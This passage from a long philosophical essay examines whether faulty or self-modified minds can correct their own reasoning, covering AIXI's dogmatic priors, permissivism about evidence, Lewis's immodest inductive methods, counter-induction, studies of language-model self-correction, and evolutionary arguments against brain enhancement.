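In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. His theoretical agent, AIXI, uses a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. A poor choice of machine can do lasting damage to such an agent, because its actions determine what evidence it gets.

Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing a *dogmatic prior*. They choose any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and imagine a trap world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives it no further reward once it does anything else. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and AIXI is 99% sure it lives in this trap world. While it does nothing, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal world, so it stays 99% sure. It can expect a reward of at most about 0.01 from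 doing anything else, so it will go on doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from that.

This can make AIXI worse than chance. In a task that rewards correct predictions of a random-looking but computable string of bits, the chosen behavior might be to get every third bit right and the others wrong. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, whereas guessing by coin toss would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter showed that some version of AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on any measure of intelligence that covers all computable environments and uses a prior of this type. For some choices of that prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the highest possible score.

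The agent's goal stays the same throughout, and it learns to predict the results of the actions it takes. Its predictions are wrong only for actions it never tries. A computable variant called AIXItl can fail more severely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that prevents it from acting at all.

Requiring that a machine be able to imitate an ordinary machine with a short translating program would not exclude such priors. The dogmatic machine in this example needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, yet that difference moves 99% of the agent's confidence onto a single trap. A random change to the prior is very unlikely to do that, because somebody has to design the trap around the chosen behavior. The theorem shows how bad the worst case is, but it doesn't show how many priors are nearly as bad. In a milder form of the problem,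 someone who is convinced that every mushroom is deadly will never eat one and so won't find out whether the belief is true.

More exploration helps an agent overcome a bad prior. Leike and Hutter mention an agent called BayesExp, which sometimes acts purely to learn. Whichever machine defines its prior, its average performance approaches the best it can achieve from its current situation. But it has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous, and it can meet this standard even after falling into an inescapable trap. In environments where every mistake is reversible, a Bayesian agent that plans far enough ahead also comes to act as well as possible in the long run. The damage from a bad prior therefore depends partly on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes.

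### Whether evidence fixes one rational attitude

Hardly anyone would call Ben's prior reasonable, but philosophers disagree about how much choice remains once such priors are ruled out. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim, while *permissivism* holds that it sometimes allows more than one. If uniqueness is true, all perfectly rational minds with the same evidence agree about everything.

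Ordinary disagreements support permissivism. Paleontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems harsh to call all but one group irrational. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that any differences in what else they know, such as the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, are hardly relevant to dinosaurs. She also thinks that uniqueness requires an absurd degree of precision, because there would have to be an exact number of black ravens, say 28, at which it became rational to believe that all ravens are black.

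Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, argued for uniqueness in 2005 with a thought experiment about pills. Suppose the evidence in a criminal trial makes it equally rational to believe that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. A juror could then choose at random between a pill that causes belief in guilt and one that causes belief in innocence, and the resulting belief would be rational either way. But this is obviously a bad way to find out what happened, so White concluded that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

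Schoenfield answers that people weigh evidence by different *epistemic standards*, which for a Bayesian include the prior. The juror thinks her own standards are the most likely to lead her to the truth, so she would refuse a pill that gave her a belief at odds with them or one that changed the standards themselves. Her verdict is not arbitrary from her own point of view, even though she accepts that someone with other reasonable standards could reach the opposite verdict.

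In *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, a reply to White, Thomas Kelly traces some of the difference to what people want from their beliefs. William James observed that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate goals. As Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, someone who believed everything would achieve the first, and someone who believed nothing the second. Two people who balance these goals differently might look at the same polls and be 70% and 60% confident that a candidate will win. Jackson and LaFore note in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that, on such a view, the evidence and a person's standards can together still settle what she should believe, so she isn't free to switch between opinions whenever she likes.

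Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards fails to answer White. The appeal does have a problem, because Ben could also say that grue is the hypothesis most likely to be true by his standards. Schoenfield would say that not all standards are reasonable, and that her opponents cannot justify theirs independently either. That is fair, but she still needs an account of which standards are reasonable. Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, makes the related demand that permissivists explain which bodies of evidence permit more than one attitude.

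Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, start by asking why people encourage one another to be rational. If all rational people draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, one person can rely on another's conclusion as if she had worked it out herself. This explains why agreement is useful, but small differences of opinion would reduce that usefulness only slightly. A forecast is still useful even if an equally rational forecaster would have said 60% instead of 70%.

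Permissivism seems right about differences of that size. Even if it is wrong, many designs could still be sound, because uniqueness concerns the conclusions a mind reaches rather than how it reaches them. A mind that has modified itself can't use either view to tell whether its new standards are still reasonable.

### Minds with limited computing power

No real mind can follow the rules exactly. A complete set of credences about a hundred yes-or-no questions has to cover 2^100 combinations of answers, or about 10^30. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact probabilistic reasoning is NP-hard even in networks that store such information compactly, so no known method runs in a manageable time on all large cases. Coherence also requires certainty about every logical truth, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no procedure can decide in general which sentences those are. Someone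 who is 50% confident in a difficult theorem because she has not seen a proof may be responding sensibly to what she knows, but she is open to a Dutch book if the theorem is true.

Real minds therefore have to approximate, and they can do it in different ways. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain disease. Two symptoms each appear in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, and a new patient has both. A doctor who treats the symptoms as independent evidence will estimate a 64% chance of disease. If the two symptoms always appear together, the second adds no information and the right answer is 31%. A colleague might instead recall a hundred typical patients, of whom 26 had both symptoms and eight of those were sick, and get 31%. But with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, she would probably remember no cases at all, so each shortcut fails in cases where the other works. Even so,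 if a further test is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 20%, both doctors will order it for this patient.

Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The agent in their proof uses a table to look up AIXI's actions for a certain number of steps. After that it can do anything, because later rewards barely affect its score. Infinitely many such agents exist, but nobody could build one, because the table would need an entry for every possible history. Experiments would have to show how many practical approximations work well.

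A mind that only approximates ideal reasoning can also make worse decisions after a change that brings it closer to the ideal. Suppose the doctor who counts the symptoms twice has learned from experience that her estimates run high, so she orders the further test only above 60%. Her estimate for this patient is 64%, so she orders it. If she corrects her arithmetic but keeps the same threshold, her estimate falls to 31% and she sends the patient home. Her estimate is more accurate, but her decision is worse, because the high threshold had been compensating for the double counting.

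## Whether faulty reasoning corrects itself

The rarity of sound minds matters less if slightly faulty minds tend to become sound. For example, a hiker who misreads a map may reach a river where she expected a road, check the map again, and learn both where she is and how to read the map. If minds usually correct their reasoning this way, a change that leaves a mind slightly unsound may not do lasting harm.

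### Correction through failed predictions

Yudkowsky gives an argument for expecting such repairs in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he thinks advanced AI would kill everyone. He uses it to explain why an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its good behavior would. He says that questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have "something like a single answer". False beliefs and faulty ways of updating beliefs both lead to wrong predictions. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks, measures how wrong a network's predictions were and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong, so it reduces both kinds of fault.

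He thinks nothing comparable pushes a mind towards one particular set of goals. If an AI's goals produce the right behavior in every training case and the wrong behavior elsewhere, its predictions can be perfect and gradient descent has no error to correct. He also believes that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, which would make good reasoning easier for training to find.

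This is compatible with his view that human brains are fragile. A process that makes millions of small adjustments, each guided by an error, can hit a small target that a surgeon with one attempt would miss. But in his argument the corrections come from outside the mind. Gradient descent is a separate program that the network normally cannot damage, and natural selection is not part of any brain. A mind that edits itself after training may have to find its mistakes with the same reasoning it has just edited.

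The contrast between beliefs and goals is also less sharp than it looks. Training can leave a false belief in place if, like the grue hypothesis, it fits every case so far. A later observation can still contradict such a belief, but not a desire.

A mind can correct itself in the way Yudkowsky describes only if its errors show up in its predictions, the feedback arrives in time, and the part of the mind that learns from errors still works.

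### What can prevent correction

Many errors reveal themselves by making predictions fail. A mind that misjudges distances will knock over cups, and one that can't add will run out of money. But a belief can also be false without making any prediction fail. The student in Yudkowsky's example of psychosis might ask his classmates whether they are conspiring against him, and they deny it. If he thinks conspirators would deny it just as readily as innocent people, he is right not to change his mind. To test his belief, he needs a question that conspirators and innocent classmates would answer differently, and he may not have one if his theory of the conspiracy is clever enough.

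Feedback can also come too late. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the first attempt to control a dangerous AI has to succeed because people cannot learn from an error that kills them. A mind that makes a fatal edit to itself cannot learn from it either. Slow feedback is a problem even when the mind survives the error. If it makes one edit a day and a fault takes a month to appear, any of about thirty edits could be the cause. With a saved copy from each day, the mind could find the faulty edit in five tests by repeatedly testing the middle copy and ruling out half the remaining edits. But if each test also takes a month, the search takes five months, and without the copies it may be impossible.

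The part that learns can be quite badly made and still work. Suppose a mind is estimating a quantity whose true value is 100, and its first estimate is 90. After each observation it moves the estimate by some multiple of the error:

| Multiple of the error | Successive estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90, 95, 97.5, 98.75 | Approaches 100 |
| 1.5 | 90, 105, 97.5, 101.25 | Overshoots, but approaches 100 |
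| 2.5 | 90, 115, 77.5, 133.75 | Moves further away |
| –0.5 | 90, 85, 77.5, 66.25 | Moves further away |

Each step multiplies the error by one minus the chosen multiple, so any multiple between 0 and 2 eventually brings the estimate as close to 100 as you like. The ideal multiple is 1, but a learner can use one far from it and still correct the error. If the multiple is below 0 or above 2, each observation makes the estimate worse.

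### Methods that rate themselves highly

A mind might try to detect faults in its learning by checking its own reliability. *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), by the philosopher David Lewis, examines what such a check can achieve. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. People can use such a method to estimate any quantity, including the accuracy of that method and its rivals. Lewis called a method *immodest* if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

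A method of reasoning that recommends itself may still be unreliable. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees the answer "Yes". A method that recommends a rival has a more serious problem. If a consumer magazine ranked the consumer magazines and put a competitor first, a reader who trusted it completely would have to read the competitor instead. Lewis concluded that a method must be immodest, or recommend itself, to deserve trust, but that immodesty is not sufficient. Someone who keeps switching to whatever her current method recommends can stop only when she reaches an immodest one, which may be excellent or unreliable.

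Whether a method is immodest depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. She expects an average penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.22 for saying 80%, and 70% has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast. If the penalty is the distance itself, she expects 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she expects to score better by claiming a certainty she doesn't have.

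Lewis applied his test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. To estimate the chance that the next ball from an urn will be red, these methods add some imaginary balls, split equally between the possible colors, to the balls drawn so far and take the proportion of red. For example, after three red and six white balls, adding one imaginary ball of each color gives 4/11. The methods differ only in how many imaginary balls they add, and those that add more learn more slowly.

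Lewis proved that, by a measure of accuracy Carnap had used, exactly one of these methods is immodest for any given sample, which seemed to settle the choice of method. But if all the balls so far are the same color, the immodest method is the one that adds no imaginary balls, and someone who has drawn a single red ball must be certain that the next will be red. Lewis found that plainly unreasonable and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy. If estimates of accuracy disregard possibilities that the evidence has ruled out, every method in the family is immodest, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

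### The counter-inductor

A mind that draws backward conclusions from experience can also pass Lewis's test. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines beings that philosophers call counter-inductors. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. They keep using this method because it has never worked before, which by their own rule is a reason to expect it to work next time.

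The reasoning in the joke is mathematically consistent. Laplace's rule for estimating chances gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another sunrise after n sunrises in a row. A counter-inductor could use 1/(n + 2) instead, so after 98 sunrises it would put the chance of another at 1%. Its method has failed 98 times by then, but it judges the method by the same rule, so those failures make it 99% confident that the method will succeed tomorrow. The two figures agree because the method succeeds exactly when the sun doesn't rise. The counter-inductor doesn't break any rule of probability. It is a Bayesian with a terrible prior, one that gives ten sunrises in a row a chance of about 1 in 40 million.

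Expecting a reversal is sometimes right. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn that starts with ten red and ten white balls. If someone draws three red and six white balls without replacing them, the next ball is red with probability 7/11. The counter-inductor wrongly expects the whole world to work this way.

A small doubt about its rule would be enough for a counter-inductor to correct itself. Suppose it starts out 99.9% confident in its reversed rule and 0.1% confident in Laplace's, and weighs the two against each other by Bayes' rule. After n sunrises, the evidence favors Laplace's rule by a factor of n × (n – 1) × … × 1. Its confidence in that rule is 42% after six sunrises, 83% after seven and above 99.9% after ten. It would never recover if it started with no doubt at all, or if it also weighed the two rules in reverse.

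It is hard to see how a thorough counter-inductor could function. It would expect food to stop nourishing it because food always had, and expect its memory to fail because its memory had always worked. Counter-induction confined to one subject is much more plausible. A roulette player who thinks a run of losses makes a win due can hold down a job and drive home safely, yet every loss makes him keener to bet again. He may also reason correctly when asked about someone else's bets, which gives him a way to correct his error that the thorough counter-inductor lacks.

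Yudkowsky has no argument that would persuade a counter-inductor, and he doesn't think one is needed. He says no argument could persuade a rock either. In his view, people have to examine their methods with the minds they have. They can ask how well simple theories have done, and whether the universe looks like one in which simple theories would do well. If they judge that a principle fails, they should replace it and look again with the improved version. This is circular, but he distinguishes it from a sheet of paper that states a false mass for a helium atom and adds that everything on the sheet is true. Nothing on the sheet explains how its author could have learned the mass, while a person can at least explain how natural selection might have produced a brain that predicts fairly well, since animals with reversed learning would soon have died out.

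He then raises the most relevant objection, that most randomly generated minds would presumably settle on something false if they reflected until all their beliefs agreed. He answers that human minds are not random because natural selection made them. That is a reasonable answer for someone who has not altered his brain, but when a mind has just rewritten part of how it learns, the answer applies only to the previous version, which selection or training produced.

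### Subjects with little feedback

Even a mind with a good record of predictions may be unreliable on subjects where mistakes seldom lead to failed predictions. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, worries that philosophy is one of them. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares AI doing philosophy to AI drawing hands, which image generators of the time often gave four or six fingers. He expected engineers to fix the hands, because people recognize a bad one at a glance, understand how hands are built, and can take as many new photographs as they need. But bad philosophy is hard to recognize, nobody has a good account of how philosophy works, and nobody can quickly produce more good examples for training. In a later comment, he reported that generators had become much better at hands.

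His earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as the opposite of mathematics, where a proof can end a debate. He compares philosophy to a computer that can revise its output forever. It may settle on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether it will revise that answer again. Philosophical disputes fit this picture. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) complains that philosophers have disagreed credibly about every significant question for millennia, and that theories return after their opponents have supposedly refuted them.

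Persistent disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is making an undetected error. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that there is often no objectively correct way to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. That may well be true of some questions in ethics, but it is less plausible for the questions a self-modifying mind faces about its own standards, such as how much weight to give simple theories, because some answers lead to more false beliefs than others.

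Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, arguing that AI could make progress quickly in philosophy because the field needs hardly any physical experiments. That speed is an advantage if the reasoning is sound. But experiments also catch physicists' mistakes, and without them a mind with a subtle fault could quickly produce a great deal of philosophy with no visible sign of error. One reader of Wei Dai's 2019 essay proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they keep agreeing as they improve. Wei Dai replied that all of them might fail on a whole class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

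A mind that is excellent at physics is more likely to correct its mistakes in philosophy if it uses the same abilities for both. If a fault affects all its reasoning, failed experiments will probably expose it, and fixing it will improve its philosophy too. But a fault that affects only its judgement of abstract arguments could survive any number of successful experiments. Wei Dai may therefore be right about some faults but not about philosophy as a whole.

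### Whether skill protects people

An experiment by Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic, first circulated in 2013, suggested that more skilled people are worse at correcting their own reasoning on political questions. They showed about 1,100 Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Most people notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works, but only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others.

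Other participants saw the same kind of table, but labeled as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream table. On the handgun table, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so liberals and conservatives with the best numerical skills disagreed more about the result than those with the worst. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, checking the arithmetic only when they dislike the obvious answer.

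That would be a case of better reasoning preserving an error, but the finding has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues failed to reproduce it in a preregistered replication in 2021. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. Some of the original pattern might also have come from what people already believed about guns rather than from political motives. So numerical skill probably does not make people more partisan in this way, but that doesn't mean it cures partisanship. Politics also offers little feedback that could correct partisan reasoning, because voters never see what would have happened under the policy they opposed.

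### Language models that check their own answers

Researchers can test self-correction more directly in language models by asking a model to review its answer without telling it whether the answer is right. Jie Huang and colleagues did this in the 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, but its score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89% after a second. The older GPT-3.5 improved from about 76% to 84% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when it should stop revising. The models could often fix a wrong answer, but they couldn't tell which of their answers were wrong.

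Those models had little training in checking their own work. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by rewarding correct final answers to problems with known solutions, without showing it worked examples. During training the model began to write longer solutions, recheck its steps and try other approaches. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, though some of that gain came from better problem-solving rather than self-correction. Zichen Liu and colleagues also found that the model DeepSeek started from already rechecked its work occasionally, which suggests that the training strengthened an existing behavior.

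Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench*, also from 2025, separates the ability to correct an error from the habit of looking for one. Tsui inserted the same mistakes either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, most of them without the kind of training R1-Zero had, the models missed on average about 64% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed 89% of this gap, which suggests that the models were able to correct these errors but often didn't use that ability on their own answers.

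R1-Zero corrects itself without outside feedback when it rechecks a solution, but it learned to do so from a great many problems whose answers a computer could check. Its self-correction is encouraging for a mind that modifies how it does mathematics or programming, as long as the modification leaves the habit of rechecking intact. It is much weaker evidence about philosophy, where DeepSeek would have had no answer key.

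## The argument from evolution: why brains are hard to upgrade

A mind that tolerates most changes has less need to correct itself afterwards. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to doubt that the human brain is this tolerant. Both are based on natural selection, but they apply to different kinds of change, and addressing one problem can make the other worse.

### Two arguments from natural selection

According to an older argument, Algernon's Law, any simple change that would make people much cleverer must have a drawback, or evolution would already have made it. Mutations keep making small changes to human brains, and a mutation tends to spread if its carriers have more surviving children. Yudkowsky therefore described the brain as at a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change makes it worse at passing on its owner's genes, although some large combination of changes might make it better.

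Yudkowsky (1997), in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a message to a mailing list, suggested what the disadvantages of greater intelligence might be. Geniuses might lose interest in having children, or provoke an angry mob. A better brain might need more food, or a head too big for the birth canal. But he was mainly thinking of cases where one ability improves by taking neurons from another, and he used a calculation to show why the loss usually outweighs the gain. Suppose that an ability works by searching through possibilities, as a chess player does, with two options at each step and one neuron for each possible outcome. Looking ten steps ahead then takes about 1,000 neurons. Another 1,000 would let it look only eleven steps ahead, a gain of 10%, while the ability they were taken from might be lost entirely. Real abilities may not work like this, and Yudkowsky offered the example only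 for the sake of discussion.

The 2009 essay adds the argument from the *ancestral range*, the conditions and internal settings under which natural selection tested the brain. For each part of the brain, that range includes the usual size and chemistry of the other parts. The success of billions of hominid brains shows only that brains work within this range. Brains have evolved to cope with losing single neurons, which happens to everyone, but selection could not favor brains that cope with a frontal cortex twice the normal size, because hardly anyone has had one. Yudkowsky granted that evolved solutions sometimes work outside the ancestral range, but thought they often don't. He also expected each change to leave the brain less able to tolerate the next.

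People have been writing for little more than 5,000 years, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. Yet ordinary children learn to read and do long division. This is good evidence that brains can cope with tasks they did not evolve for, but much weaker evidence that they can cope with physical changes, because children learn these skills with brains of the usual size and chemistry.

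A change that a mutation could easily make has probably happened to somebody already, so Algernon's Law applies to it, but the ancestral-range argument hardly does. A silicon chip implanted in the brain may have no hidden drawback, because no mutation could have produced it, but the ancestral-range argument applies because nothing in the brain evolved to work with it. If people defend an enhancement by pointing out that evolution could never have tried it, they also give a reason to worry that the rest of the brain won't work properly with it.

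### Williams syndrome

Yudkowsky took his main example of an unbalanced brain from *The Symbolic Species*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with Williams syndrome are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. They often talk fluently but struggle with arithmetic and with simple problems about shapes. Deacon reported that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while their frontal lobes are about normal. He suggested that signals from the frontal lobes, including some social emotions, therefore dominate more than they should, as one person speaking normally would dominate a conversation if everybody else whispered. People with the syndrome might then practice speech a lot but other abilities very little. Yudkowsky worried that enlarging the frontal cortex could upset the balance in the same way as shrinking everything else.

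The part about shapes has held up well. *Dorsal visual stream and LIMK1* compares 31 children with the syndrome to 64 others and reports less gray matter in the intraparietal sulcus, a fold toward the back of the brain that helps people judge shapes and positions. This region was also less active when children with the syndrome played a game like Tetris. *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents* reports the same low activity during two spatial tasks but not during two face tasks. During the face tasks, another region, the fusiform gyrus, was unusually active.

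Deacon's explanation of the sociability looks more doubtful. The fusiform gyrus is on the underside of the brain, well behind the frontal lobes, although a frontal signal to pay attention to faces might excite it. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* links the sociability to two of the missing genes, GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, which may act through the hormone oxytocin. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues reported that threatening faces provoked less activity than usual in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, while threatening scenes provoked more. Responses were also abnormal in the part of the frontal cortex that helps regulate the amygdala. The frontal cortex may therefore have too little control over social behavior, not too much as Deacon thought. This would also help explain why people with the syndrome, who aren't afraid of strangers, often have phobias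 about other things, as *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* reports.

The syndrome is not much of an enhancement either. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* reports that people with the syndrome are better at language than at other things, and that many of them are socially isolated. The syndrome is also a poor model of an enlarged frontal cortex, because people who have it lack one of their two copies of about 26 neighboring genes from conception, which can narrow the aorta as well as alter the brain. Mild or moderate intellectual disability is common, but they can usually hold a conversation and form sensible beliefs about ordinary things, so their minds are far from the ruined mind that Yudkowsky feared.

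### Psychosis

Yudkowsky's other example does involve a ruined mind. He inferred that the chemical imbalance behind it is slight from researchers' failure to identify it in many fMRI studies. But fMRI tracks oxygen in the blood and can't measure neurotransmitters directly, so it could miss even a large imbalance. PET scans, which follow radioactive tracers, are better suited to detecting one. In 2012, Oliver Howes and colleagues combined many PET studies and found that people with schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic disorder, made and released more dopamine in one part of the brain. They differed from healthy people by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, which is substantial for psychiatry.

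The difference in dopamine activity between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is small enough for the two groups to overlap. If dopamine levels follow a bell curve, about one healthy person in five has more of this activity than the average patient. Those people would be psychotic too if extra dopamine were enough to cause psychosis, so something else must usually go wrong as well. Geneticists have linked schizophrenia to hundreds of common variants, most with tiny effects, and patients differ considerably. Yudkowsky himself mentioned that drugs, brain tumors and lack of sleep can also cause psychosis, and a tumor is a large disturbance.

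He wondered whether modern diets, with the wrong balance of omega-3 and omega-6 fats, had pushed brains out of the ancestral range and made psychosis more likely, though he called this a random hypothesis. A small trial published in 2010 suggested that fish oil could prevent psychosis in young people at high risk, but a larger trial in 2017 found no benefit. Roughly 3% of people have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. Psychosis shows that a brain can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence that brains fail easily, because most people never develop it despite a great deal of natural variation in brain chemistry.

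### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg propose the evolutionary optimality challenge as a way to separate promising enhancements from unpromising ones. For any proposed enhancement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer.

- *Changed tradeoffs*: conditions are different now. A craving for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but it harms them when there is always a chocolate bar nearby.
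- *Value discordance*: people want things that natural selection did not favor. A drug that made people more compassionate might have led a hunter-gatherer to spare enemies who later came back to attack him, yet many people would still want others to be more compassionate.
- *Evolutionary restrictions*: people can do things that evolution could not. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually, but a surgeon can remove the whole organ at once.

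If none of these answers works, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to have a hidden drawback. A good answer removes one reason for pessimism, but the enhancement could still fail for other reasons. Not knowing why a trait evolved is a reason for caution, though they think good trial results can outweigh it.

The appendix illustrates how evolution can get stuck at a local optimum. Yudkowsky had already seen this as a way around Algernon's Law in his guide from the 1990s. He hoped to combine changes that would be harmful alone but would compensate for one another, a combination that evolution would take eons to assemble. The doctor who counts symptoms twice and sets her threshold too high would benefit from such a package, because she needs to correct both faults together.

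Evolution may also have had too little time. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage would take 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Many helpful mutations never spread that far, because chance eliminates them while they are still rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that a mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading. If 100,000 children were born in each generation for 200,000 years, each with about 70 new mutations, every possible one-letter change to human DNA would have occurred about six times. A change with a 1% advantage would then have had about an 11% chance of spreading, compared with about 70% for one with a 10% advantage. Algernon's Law is therefore most convincing for changes that would have helped our ancestors a great deal, or that many different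 mutations could have produced.

The challenge also applies to new ways of thinking. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses it to defend statistics. A hunter-gatherer who heard that a lion had eaten someone was right to worry, because it had probably happened nearby. A modern American who hears about a shark attack may be hearing about one victim among 300 million people. One commenter, who had devoted half of a master's thesis to the challenge, objected that it covers a trait's evolutionary history but not how the trait works now. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to alter a brain, because the history that might explain why people crave sugar doesn't show which connections a surgeon should leave alone.

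Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, revised the test without changing its basic idea. They renamed two of the answers "altered tradeoffs" and "evolutionary incapacity", and reworded the challenge to ask about a "beneficial enhancement". The word "beneficial" matters because they count any improvement beyond the normal range as an enhancement, including sweat glands that produce more sweat, and there is no need to explain why people did not evolve a change that would not benefit them. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan had criticized the original for assuming that evolution makes organisms optimal. Bostrom and his coauthors replied that overrating evolution would only make the test raise more false alarms. That is a fair defense of a test for choosing promising enhancements, but if the test often raises false alarms, failing it is weak evidence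 that a change would do harm.

### More acetylcholine, a bigger brain and less sleep

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay used a similar test to cast doubt on drugs that improve memory by raising levels of acetylcholine, a neurotransmitter involved in attention and learning. The brain already makes acetylcholine, and many different mutations could presumably make it produce more, so evolutionary restrictions are a poor explanation for why it doesn't produce more already. Saving energy isn't a much better one, because making a little more of one chemical would take little energy. A reader of the essay suggested that the brain avoids storing things a hunter-gatherer would have had no use for. If so, the tradeoff has changed, and a student might gain from remembering more.

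But another possible drawback hasn't changed. The brain lowers its acetylcholine during deep sleep, when it consolidates some of the day's memories. A drug that kept the level high all night might help people learn facts but make them worse at retaining them, so it doesn't clearly pass the challenge. Bostrom and colleagues mention a similar unexpected side effect in "Doogie" mice, which geneticists had engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain.

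The argument from evolution is much weaker against making brains bigger. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. The mother's pelvis, which has to be narrow enough for walking, also limits brain size at birth. But food is now plentiful in rich countries, and surgeons can deliver a large-headed baby by cesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore supported interventions that would moderately increase brain growth before birth or in infancy, if researchers could find any. The ancestral-range argument also gives little reason to oppose a moderate increase, because healthy adults' brains already differ in volume by hundreds of cubic centimeters.

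The benefit would probably be small, though. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, but a 2022 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found about 0.24, which means brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. Doubling brain size might do more, but no human ancestor had a brain that large, and the case for a moderate increase doesn't extend to doubling.

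In 1997, Yudkowsky imagined a drug that doubled the speed of neurons but made them use eight times as much energy. He thought this would get round Algernon's Law. The brain alone would then use 1.6 times as much energy as the whole body does now, raising the body's total consumption to 2.4 times its present level. He recognised that the user might need cooling or might collapse from a racing heart, but he expected modern medicine to cope. However, cooling and medical care would not ensure that neurons tuned to work together at one speed still did so at another.

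Bostrom and Sandberg were most cautious about the proposal to sleep less. Sleep almost certainly does something besides saving energy that people still need, and stimulants such as modafinil, which keep them alert, may not replace it. If sleep only saved energy, people could take these drugs and eat a little more to make up the difference. But Christopher Jung and colleagues found in 2011 that staying awake all night added only about 7%, or roughly 130 calories, to the energy that volunteers used in 24 hours. That saving seems too small to explain why an animal would lie unconscious for hours within reach of predators.

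### Modularity, robustness and speed

Several readers of the 2009 essay pointed out that natural selection favored having children rather than being intelligent. One restated the evolutionary argument as the claim that there is no easy way to make a person have more children on the Pleistocene savanna without serious side effects. This claim is much less discouraging for people who want enhancements for other purposes, and Yudkowsky had allowed for this point by calling enhancements an *evolutionary* disadvantage. The objection doesn't affect the ancestral-range argument, because the parts of a brain can depend on one another whatever selection favored.

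Another reader objected that organisms are modular, meaning that their parts are partly self-contained. Surgeons can transplant kidneys, although kidneys did not evolve to be transplanted. But a kidney connects to the body mainly through an artery, a vein and a tube to the bladder, whereas about 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of the brain. A replacement part with that many connections is much harder to fit. Williams syndrome suggests that the brain is modular to some degree, since the missing genes affect spatial reasoning much more than speech. Yudkowsky took this pattern as a warning about balance, but it is also evidence that damage can stay partly contained.

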